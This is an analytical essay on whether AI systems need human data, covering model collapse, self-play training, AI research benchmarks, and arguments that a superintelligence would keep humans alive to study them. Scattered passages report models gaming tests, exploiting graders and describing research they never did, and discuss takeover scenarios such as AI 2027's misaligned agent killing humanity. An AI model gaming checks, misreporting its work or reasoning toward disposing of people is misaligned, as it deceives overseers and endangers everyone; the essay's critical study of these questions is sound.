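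The jackrabbit example makes the damage look more complete than it was. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an earlier version of this experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. The models also generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which would narrow the data more than random sampling. Still, the later models were clearly worse and made errors the first model would never have made.

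The experiment also discarded all or nearly all of the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping everything. They trained chains of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one set of chains, each model's stories replaced the earlier ones. In the other, they were added to the original stories and all the earlier synthetic ones. Error rose with every generation when the old stories were replaced, but stayed level or fell when they were kept.

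The second set also had more data to train on, so the researchers ran a third version with equally large but entirely synthetic datasets. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules showed a similar pattern. For a model that generates faces, keeping the old data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

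Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship between $d$ inputs and an output. Each generation adds $T$ data points with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If new data replace old, the error after $n$ generations, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

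If new data join the old, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The first error grows without limit, while the second never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value.

| What generation $n$ learns from | Growth of error | Error at generation 100, if the first model's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic batch | $n$ | 100 |
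| Only synthetic data, but $n$ times as much | $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ | 5.2 |
| Original data and every synthetic batch | $1+\frac14+\dots+\frac1{n^2}$ | 1.6 |

Accumulated data dilutes the error from each new batch. By the hundredth generation, a new batch is only 1% of the data, so its noise moves the fitted line 1% as far as it would alone and adds one ten-thousandth as much squared error. These additions to the squared error shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The original data are also only 1% of the total by then, but they still have a large influence because every synthetic batch came from a model trained on them.

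The heights example changes in the same way. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what happens to a normal distribution if each model learns from all the earlier data, using the corrected estimate of variance. The expected variance settles at

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

For $n=100$, that is 98.4% of the original, however many generations follow. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and again found collapse when they replaced the data but not when they added to it.

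Training on all the accumulated data takes more computing with each generation, which may be unrealistic. Kazdan and colleagues therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose higher than when models were trained on all the data, but in most cases it still levelled off.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "original" data that kept the later models stable in the stories experiment were already synthetic. Because those two models had learned from human text, the experiment doesn't show that an AI could have started without people. But it does suggest that the text retained across a chain of models can be useful even if no human wrote it, which matters a good deal for the usefulness argument.

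### How much protection the old data give

Some researchers are less optimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified type of model, that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent model collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

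Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and compares the result with a model trained only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing. Both groups can be right, because an error that levels off at 1.6 times the original is bounded but still 60% higher.

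Adding data doesn't always work either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if some standard assumptions hold and each generation has enough samples. The paper also gives artificial examples where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

An AI that wants to keep learning needs more than bounded error, though. In the straight-line case, a chain of models that keeps all its data stops losing information but gains none, so it never does better than its first model.

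### Adding information by checking

A chain of models can improve if something outside it sorts the good output from the bad. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes a test on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times as many as its generator had learned from, did worse than the generator. When a verifier chose the examples, the new model did better than the generator if the verifier scored above about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is choosing at random and 1 is never making a mistake.

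The verifier can be a person or a better model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits deteriorated badly without checking, but when a verifier rejected poor ones, they ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier only accepted or rejected each image, but each decision carried a little information that the generator didn't have.

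However, the model eventually learns the verifier's mistakes as well. Suppose the right answer is 10, the model starts at 7 and the verifier favours answers near 11. The model improves as it moves towards 10, then gets worse and settles at 11. Yi and colleagues prove a general version of this for the straight-line case. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model settles but not where. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in mathematical reasoning when developers used a reward model to filter the same amount of synthetic data each round. Increasing the amount each round mostly gave steadier progress.

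Results like these weaken the case that human text is the best training material for every purpose. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified selection of synthetic data beat unchecked data by a wide margin and sometimes beat the full human-written dataset.

The collapse results show that a chain of models needs to keep its original data or receive new information from outside. Neither has to come from living people. The original data can be an archive, and the new information can come from a measuring instrument or a program that checks answers. Shumailov and colleagues recommend preserving the original data and ensuring a continuing supply of data that language models didn't generate. They expect records of real human interactions to become more valuable, which seems right for companies that serve people. But the supply could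 also include telescope images and the results of chemistry experiments.

An archive goes out of date. In the experiments, what the models are learning stays the same, but in reality people coin new words and change their minds. A collection of text that ended in 2026 would contain nothing about a virus that appeared in 2040. An AI with its own laboratories could study the virus directly, but it could find out what people in 2040 liked to read only if people still existed then. Whether losing that information would matter to the AI depends on whether its goals involve people.

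## How far AI can learn without humans

A program that checks answers can be used to train a model as well as to filter its output. The model learns from whether each attempt succeeded, so it can improve without anyone showing it what a good attempt looks like. This approach had early success in board games, because the winner can be determined from the rules.

### Learning from results

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves in about 30 million positions from human games. It then improved through *self-play*, playing against versions of itself and learning from the results. In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with the rules and a neural network with random settings.

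For each position, the network gives a probability $p_a$ for every possible move $a$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then looks ahead, mostly along the moves the network favours, and arrives at better probabilities $\pi_a$. It plays by these until the game ends and the rules give the actual result $z$. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large, training reduces

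$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win, and the second is large when it gave little weight to moves that looked good after searching ahead. A better network makes the next search more accurate, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

After three days and nearly five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

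Go is unusually well suited to learning without humans. The rules determine the best move in every position, so the program needed no further facts, only enough computing to work out what the rules imply.

Language models can learn in a similar way from *verifiable rewards*, which are scores that a program computes by checking an answer. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. A common method subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43. The two correct attempts then count as +1.73 and the six wrong ones as −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. People usually have to supply the problem and its answer, but they don't have to write out a good solution.

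Computer code allows a richer check, because a computer can run a model's program on many inputs and check the outputs. A model can pass without solving the problem by writing code that recognises the test inputs, so testers keep some inputs hidden. Proof checkers are harder to exploit. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an invalid step fails however persuasive it is. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its formal statement matches the intended problem.

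AI can learn physical tasks in simulators. A simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking, but it may learn a way of walking that works only because the simulated floor has the wrong friction. Physical experiments don't have that problem. If an AI predicts how fast liver enzymes will break down a compound, a laboratory can measure the actual rate and the AI can learn from the difference. Experiments are slow and need equipment, but they supply facts that self-play can't.

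OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a test that compares models' predictions with reported values, including laboratory measurements. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit over 99 problems. This was a test rather than training, and human chemists had published those values, but a laboratory could use the same comparison as a reward to train a model.

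### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more while working with a proof checker.

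They want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as a change in someone's heart rate or in carbon dioxide levels. People can still supply some of these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than a rating from someone who has only read the recipe. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Investors evidently take the idea seriously, but experiments will have to show how much human data an agent could do without.

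### Absolute Zero and its successors

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove people from one stage of training. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a single language model that generates problems and then solves them.

The model writes a short Python program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice to make sure it gives the same output each time, and that output becomes part of the problem. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answer.

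To keep the problems at a useful level, the researchers reward the model for setting ones that it can solve only some of the time. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75. One that it always or never solves scores zero, since the model would learn little from it.

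This removed the thousands of human-written problems and answers that similar systems use at the same stage, but kept everything before that stage. The main versions started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned from human text and code. People had also built Python, chosen the three kinds of problem, written the instructions and supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged. The researchers say the model could have started without the seed.

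The 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined average on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier system of its kind had scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-made examples. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the practice problems were about code.

The starting model made a large difference:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after |
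|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

With Llama, a method that used human-made problems did slightly better, reaching 20.5. So self-play seems to build on what a model has already learned from people, and it helps some models much more than others. Zhao and colleagues showed that an AI can improve at this kind of skill without people writing new practice problems, but not that it could have reached the same level without ever learning from human text.

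Later systems applied the approach beyond code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to search for information without a prepared set of questions and answers, and they match or exceed strong systems trained with one. *MM-Zero* (2026) again starts with models that had learned from human data, and has them generate their own images to reason about. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of setting and solving problems.

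Writing is much harder for AI to learn without humans, because a Python program can't check whether an essay is good. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language tasks often lack a reliable automatic check, and that SPICE, a self-play system that draws on documents, still depends on human-written text. Using another model as the judge doesn't fully solve this, because the model being trained eventually learns the judge's mistakes too.

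### Starting from nothing

All of these systems except AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero depended in some way on human examples. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also uses none. It starts with two small networks with random settings. One writes programs in a very simple language, and the other learns to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

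The researchers rewarded the program-writer for programs that would push the learner further in the direction in which it had recently been improving. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are very hard to predict and teach the learner nothing. The program-writer soon found the Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences. Of these, only simple arithmetic sequences appeared in a sample of 164 million randomly chosen programs.

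The learner then had to predict English text, images, speech and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with more computing. It also learned to reverse strings and add numbers from a few examples. The researchers used some natural text and DNA to choose training settings, so people's data had a small indirect influence. None of the models had more than 25 million parameters. A method based on artificial grammars did better on text and code.

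Cowsik and colleagues suggest that prediction error $L$ has separate parts:

$$L=L_0+\frac{a}{R^{\,p}}+\frac{b}{F^{\,q}}+\frac{c}{N^{\,s}}$$

$N$ is the size of the model and $L_0$ is the error that nothing can remove. $R$ measures the model's exposure to regular patterns that occur almost everywhere, such as repetition and nesting. $F$ measures its exposure to facts that could have been otherwise, such as the height of Everest or the English word for bread. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase $R$ as long as computing power is available, but it can't increase $F$. The researchers conclude that facts about a particular world have to come from interacting with that world.

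Human data has a smaller role under this conclusion than it may seem. An AI can't deduce the height of Everest, but it could measure the mountain without human help. It would need living people only for new facts that people create, such as new words.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

By autumn 2026, AI had gone far beyond practice problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said, as quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

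Other results needed less guidance. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. People chose the problems. According to Mowshowitz, the model was given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check.

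The models behind these results first learned from human text, including a great deal of mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes its model as the product of both this initial training and reinforcement learning. The proofs are therefore poor evidence that AI could have done without human text. They do show that a system trained on human text can go beyond what any of its writers knew, since nobody had a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the system to copy.

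In one physics test, an AI model corrected its examiners. Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day. They first marked nearly 90% of GPT-6 Astra's answers correct. When they asked the model to compare its answers with theirs, it identified subtle errors in the human answers, and its final score was 49 out of 50, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). Each correct answer took one prompt and less than $3 of computing on average. Raju doesn't plan a second set, because the participants had already contributed the hardest problems they could.

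Those problems tested known methods rather than fundamentally new discoveries. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) adds that models are still worse at choosing an important problem or knowing when to change direction than at solving problems with checkable answers.

### Where people still give the verdict

People no longer have a clear advantage over AI in research as a whole, but they may still have one in parts of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce problems such as deception in other models, and used public benchmarks to judge which methods worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

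Skill at designing experiments can also be measured if somebody has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Choosing a research problem seems to be harder for AI than designing a study. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that new models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to come up with better questions.

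*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined a similar skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed clearly and came from researchers who were confident in their scoring. Models had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

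With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by plus or minus about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have scored close to chance. A commenter discussing *TASTE* online objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models did little thinking. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models.

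If more capable models do score below chance, ignorance about research is unlikely to be the reason, since it would put them near 50%. They may disagree with the researchers about what makes a good proposal, as Zvi suggests. The test can't show who is right, because it counts whichever proposal the researchers preferred as the right answer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. It scores proposals by how closely they match what human researchers later published, and AI proposals fall well short. But a good idea that nobody pursued would also get a low score.

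A Carnegie Mellon test described by Inc. Russia gives stronger reasons not to leave research entirely to current models. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and about 114 failed a check of scientific honesty, usually because the models described work they hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the models' own records. People are useful for catching these problems, but a program could also compare a paper with the records, and GPT-6 Astra judged the papers in this test. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time.

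### What people are paid for

Developers spend a lot on human expertise. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade tasks for AI, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. There is also a market for recordings of manual work. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that year on workers in India who wore cameras while folding towels so that robots could learn from the footage.

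Such payments are good evidence that people's data is valuable now, but high prices also give developers a reason to look for something cheaper. At $85 an hour, paying an expert to spend eight hours on one of Raju's physics problems would cost $680, compared with less than $3 for the model. Sherburn's best model cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts. When models can do a task for less, experts can move on to harder ones, and so far they have. Whether they can keep doing so depends on what developers need them for.

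### A source of facts or the standard of success

People can supply data in two roles. They are a *source* when they know something about the world that an AI is trying to learn, and the *standard* when their opinion determines what counts as success. If people disagreed with a perfect instrument about the strength of a steel beam, they would be wrong, because they are a source on that question. No instrument could overrule them on whether they enjoyed a cake, because there they are the standard.

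Raju's physicists were a source. They wrote the answer key, but when the model disagreed with it, they checked the physics and changed the key. Recordings of towel-folding are also a source, since a robot that can try folding a towel itself can see whether it worked.

Graphic design is closer to the other case. Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design* describes a separate dataset, also called TASTE, in which AI judges disagreed with professional designers about layout, colour and typography. If the aim is to make posters that designers admire, the AI judges were wrong. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted.

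Safety research falls somewhere in between. Researchers' preferences are the standard in Baig and colleagues' test, but the research is meant to make AI safer, and a proposal that every expert loved could still fail to do that. For that purpose, experts are a valuable source of evidence about which proposals will work, because finding out directly may take years. An AI might not need their judgment once it could run the proposed studies quickly and see which ones worked.

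As instruments, experiments and archives improve, they compete more with people as a source of information, and premise 2 of the usefulness argument becomes harder to defend. People can be much harder to replace as a standard for judging an AI's work, but only if the AI already has a goal involving people. Current systems work towards such goals because their developers have human customers. An AI that wanted to build as many telescopes as possible would have no use for human opinions of them unless those opinions helped it build more.

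Even an AI trained on human approval might not need people. Its goal could be a high score from the reward model used in place of human judges, and it could keep earning that score after people were gone.

As long as people have money or power, an indifferent AI might also need to know what they want, as a record company needs to know what its customers like. That would give it a reason to study people's tastes, and perhaps to satisfy them, but not to keep people around, because an AI that got rid of its customers would no longer need to please them.

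## Whether a superintelligence would want living humans to study

An AI with no customers and no use for human labour might still want to keep humans alive to study them, just as a biologist may keep frogs in a tank for years to watch them. On this version of the usefulness argument, an AI that got rid of humanity would destroy information that exists nowhere else.

### Complexity and value

*AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep people, because its model of humanity could never be as complete as humanity itself. The essay relies partly on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a string of bits $x$, this is

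$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

where $U$ is some fixed computer, $p$ is a program for it and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. A million zeros have very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. So do the first million digits of pi, which look random but come from a short calculation. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are too few short programs to go round. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

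The essay suggests that the shortest complete description of a person's life might be as long as the life itself. That is probably too strong, given how much people repeat themselves, but the description would certainly be very long. However, being complex doesn't make a record valuable. A record of a million coin tosses is about as complex as a million bits can be, and hardly anyone would pay to store it.

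Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a choice. If $u(a)$ is how well an action $a$ turns out and $x$ is the data, the data are worth

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid x]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

which is the expected result of choosing after seeing the data, minus the expected result of choosing without them. Suppose an AI wants to build a telescope on one of two mountains, only one of which has clear skies. A telescope there is worth 100 units to the AI, and one on the cloudy mountain is worth nothing. With no idea which is which, it can expect 50. A single truthful bit naming the clear mountain raises that to 100, so the bit is worth 50. A trillion coin tosses leave the figure at 50 and are worth nothing. What a full record of human life would be worth depends on what the AI is trying to do.

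One reader of *AI Needs Us?* objected that its argument also applies to the digits of pi. The only way to know more digits is to calculate them, so the reader argued that an AI bent on learning would build ever larger computers to do it, and could use the atoms in people to build them. The author replied that such an AI would prefer more complex subjects, and that humanity is more complex than pi.

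The author is right about pi by Kolmogorov's measure, but radioactive decay also ranks far above pi by that measure. A Geiger counter beside a lump of uranium clicks at unpredictable times, and the record of those clicks barely compresses. An AI that ranked subjects by complexity alone might therefore study radioactive decay instead of people. To prefer people, it would need a goal that made facts about them matter, but the argument was supposed to work without assuming such a goal.

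A supporter could choose a measure that gives noise a low score, such as the physicist Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. Logical depth is low for a string of zeros and for coin tosses, and presumably high for living things, which took billions of years to evolve. This seems a better account of what is special about people. But a very deep object can still be useless for a particular goal, such as choosing where to build a telescope.

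### Could a simulation replace the original?

The essay also argues that people may be *computationally irreducible*, a term from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to work through every step. A savings account is reducible because a formula gives its balance after 500 years without calculating the balance for each earlier year, but human society probably has no such formula.

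Irreducibility implies that something has to run every step of the process, but it doesn't have to be living people. An AI could simulate the steps on a computer, perhaps much faster than people live through them.

Chaos is a better reason to doubt that a simulation would match the real thing. *AI Needs Us?* uses the example of balls colliding on a table. To predict the ninth collision, one has to allow for the gravity of a person standing nearby, and by the 56th, according to the physicist Michael Berry, for an electron 10 billion light years away. If each collision multiplies an initial error $\delta_0$ by a factor $r$, the error after $n$ collisions is

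$$\delta_n=\delta_0\,r^n$$

With $r=10$, measuring the starting positions a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only six collisions. Human lives also depend on small accidents, such as who sits next to whom on a train, so even a superintelligence probably couldn't calculate who would be president of France in 2090.

A superintelligence may not need to predict what each person will do. Meteorologists can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next May, but they know roughly how often it rains there in May. Similarly, a simulation could be accurate about what people tend to do while getting every individual wrong. The essay argues in reply that exceptions matter most, because an unexpected invention or cultural shift could upset the AI's forecasts. That is a good reason for an AI to watch people closely while it shares a planet with them, but as with customers,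 the reason would no longer apply once the people were gone.

### Lessons for meeting a rival

Supporters have therefore looked for something in human life that would be useful to an AI whatever its goals were. One proposal is that an AI would value human data as preparation for war with other AIs. An AI that makes paperclips, for example, might one day meet one that makes screwdrivers as both spread through space. It would want to learn every pattern it could before then. Simulations would only work out the implications of patterns it already had, so it would have to look for new ones in the outside world, which is mostly rock, gas and empty space. On this view, humanity is a rich source of training data, and the AI would leave people alone to avoid contaminating it.

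The proposal is right that new facts have to come from outside a simulation, but it undervalues how much an AI can learn inside one, as AlphaGo Zero did. Its weakest step is the inference that humans are worth keeping because they might help the AI in a war, since nearly everything might. The AI could use the same planet to build weapons, or to breed organisms designed to behave in surprising ways. Supporters would have to show that the AI is likely to gain more from ordinary human life than from any of these uses, and it's hard to see how they could.

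A reader who answered Sotala's 2012 request suggested more narrowly that many superintelligences, though not all, would study their own origins to work out what kinds of aliens they might meet. The reader thought even an AI that cared only about making gold atoms would do this. Human history may be irreplaceable for this purpose, because it is the only known case of a species building AI.

Others in the discussion doubted that this would keep anyone alive for long. One guessed that a single generation of people would supply more than enough data, while the reader who made the suggestion thought the subject might last for billions of years. Sotala argued that even if the subject were inexhaustible, studying humans would have to be a better use of resources than the alternatives, and that an AI could learn about aliens from other AIs, from animals or from life forms it had designed as experiments.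 A large part of the original suggestion also involved preserved records and historical simulations, which don't require living people.

### An AI that is curious by design

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wants AI to seek to understand the universe for its own sake. People would then be useful to it as part of what it wanted to understand. He told an audience in 2023 that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

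Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. He said Mars is rather boring because it is mostly rocks. He argued that an AI that wiped out humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells and would lose the chance to see how people develop. In his view, understanding the universe requires more kinds of intelligence as well as more of it, so he thought a few more copies of the same robot would not be worth losing the human race.

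The comparison at the margin is a good one. If an AI already has a trillion identical robots, one more teaches it almost nothing, while a species it hasn't finished studying may still teach it a good deal. But the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the AI could instead turn the same matter into something more interesting than people, or make a million different varieties of robot. Musk answered that people are at least more interesting than rocks, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. He also said he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi called Musk's ideas about AI's goals "confused at best".

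Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that chess programs win without anything like a human player's determination, and suggests that a superintelligence could investigate the world without anything like human fascination. Developers might still train it to value discovery for its own sake, so this objection is stronger against relying on curiosity to appear by default than against Musk's plan. For an AI that did value interesting things, Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point as Patel. Another reader of *AI Needs Us?* made the point well, saying that people, like rocks, are something the AI would happen to find, and that things built to be interesting will usually be more interesting.

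An AI's curiosity about humans could also run out. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026, Musk said that if people live in a simulation, whoever runs it will have cut off the dull ones. His advice was "Don't be boring", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*. By that reasoning, people whom an AI kept alive because they were interesting would be safe only until it had seen enough.

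Musk's latest statement came in an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026. In the Chinese translation published by Huxiu, he compares a superintelligence watching human nations to people who watch rival groups of chimpanzees and take notes. Chimpanzees are a mixed precedent, because people find them fascinating and have set aside reserves for them, but have also cleared much of their forest and tested vaccines on captive ones. Musk once told Axios, in *Elon Musk*, that as humans became cleverer, they had pushed other primates into small habitats.

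He also said in the Tablet interview that people should remain as a backup in case digital intelligence turns out to be fragile, which is close to Vinge's argument. In the same interview, he said developers should try to teach AI to value human freedom. An AI that did would have a reason to spare people even if it found them boring. That may be a better plan than relying on the AI's curiosity, but it no longer relies on people being useful to the AI.

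### Keeping the information without the people

An AI that did want to know about humanity could keep records instead of people. *If Anyone Builds It* describes scenarios in which the AI preserves brains, or stores a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, and perhaps sells a copy to aliens. In some, it occasionally runs digital people in a controlled setting. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider any of this a happy ending.

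AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, shows how an AI could be curious and still exterminate humans. Its misaligned AI, Agent-4, develops drives towards knowledge and curiosity during training but almost no concern for what people want. In the scenario's "race" ending, its successors kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, and robots then scan the victims' brains and store the results for future study or revival. The AI also has human-like creatures that approve of whatever it does. An AI could, without inconsistency, value the information in people's heads and have no objection to killing them to get it. The scenario is fiction, though, and isn't evidence that events would go this way.

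How well a record could substitute for living humans depends on the kind of record. An *upload*, a digital copy of a person's brain that runs as software, could answer questions that nobody had thought to ask before, which a library can't. It would even have advantages over the original person. An experimenter could ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time, and restore it to its earlier state after each trial so that it never remembered the last one. A living person would remember the earlier trials, and might become suspicious and answer differently.

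Nobody has made an upload of a human, and it might be very hard to do. Until an AI could make one, it would have to study living people or rely on models of their behaviour. In the discussion of *AI Needs Us?*, one reader accepted that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations. The reader added that it could dispense with them once it had succeeded, though it might want to keep the originals for checking. Checking would matter if the AI wanted its simulations to keep matching what real people did. If it only wanted examples of how creatures like humans behave, a simulated society that drifted away from the real one might serve as well.

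The essay borrows a moral objection to simulating humans from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation detailed enough to be accurate might contain conscious beings, and switching it off would kill them. An AI that cared about that would probably care about biological humans too, so the objection would not deter an indifferent AI.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose, though, that only living people would do. An AI might still not want eight billion of them. If it wants to know what share of people have some trait, and the true share is $p$, a random sample of $n$ people gives an estimate with a standard error, or typical error, of

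$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If half of people have a trait, a sample of 10,000 people estimates that share with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. With 8 billion people, the standard error is about 0.0006 percentage points. This second figure treats everyone alive today as a sample of all the people who might have lived, which is closer to what a scientist would want to know about. A complete count has no sampling error if the aim is only to describe the people alive today. Having 800,000 times as many people makes the estimate about 900 times as precise, but few decisions depend on whether a share is 50% or 50.001%.

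The amount that people do is also surprisingly small when measured in bits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people typing, moving, perceiving and remembering all process information at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that change the outcome. A typist who presses a different key adds information, but one who presses the same key in a slightly different way does not. At that rate, all of humanity produces

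$$8\times10^9\times10=8\times10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}$$

or 80 gigabits per second, even if nobody sleeps. A single fast network cable in a data centre can carry that. A year of it would fill about 10,000 large hard drives. Ten thousand people would produce 100 kilobits per second, less than it takes to stream a song.

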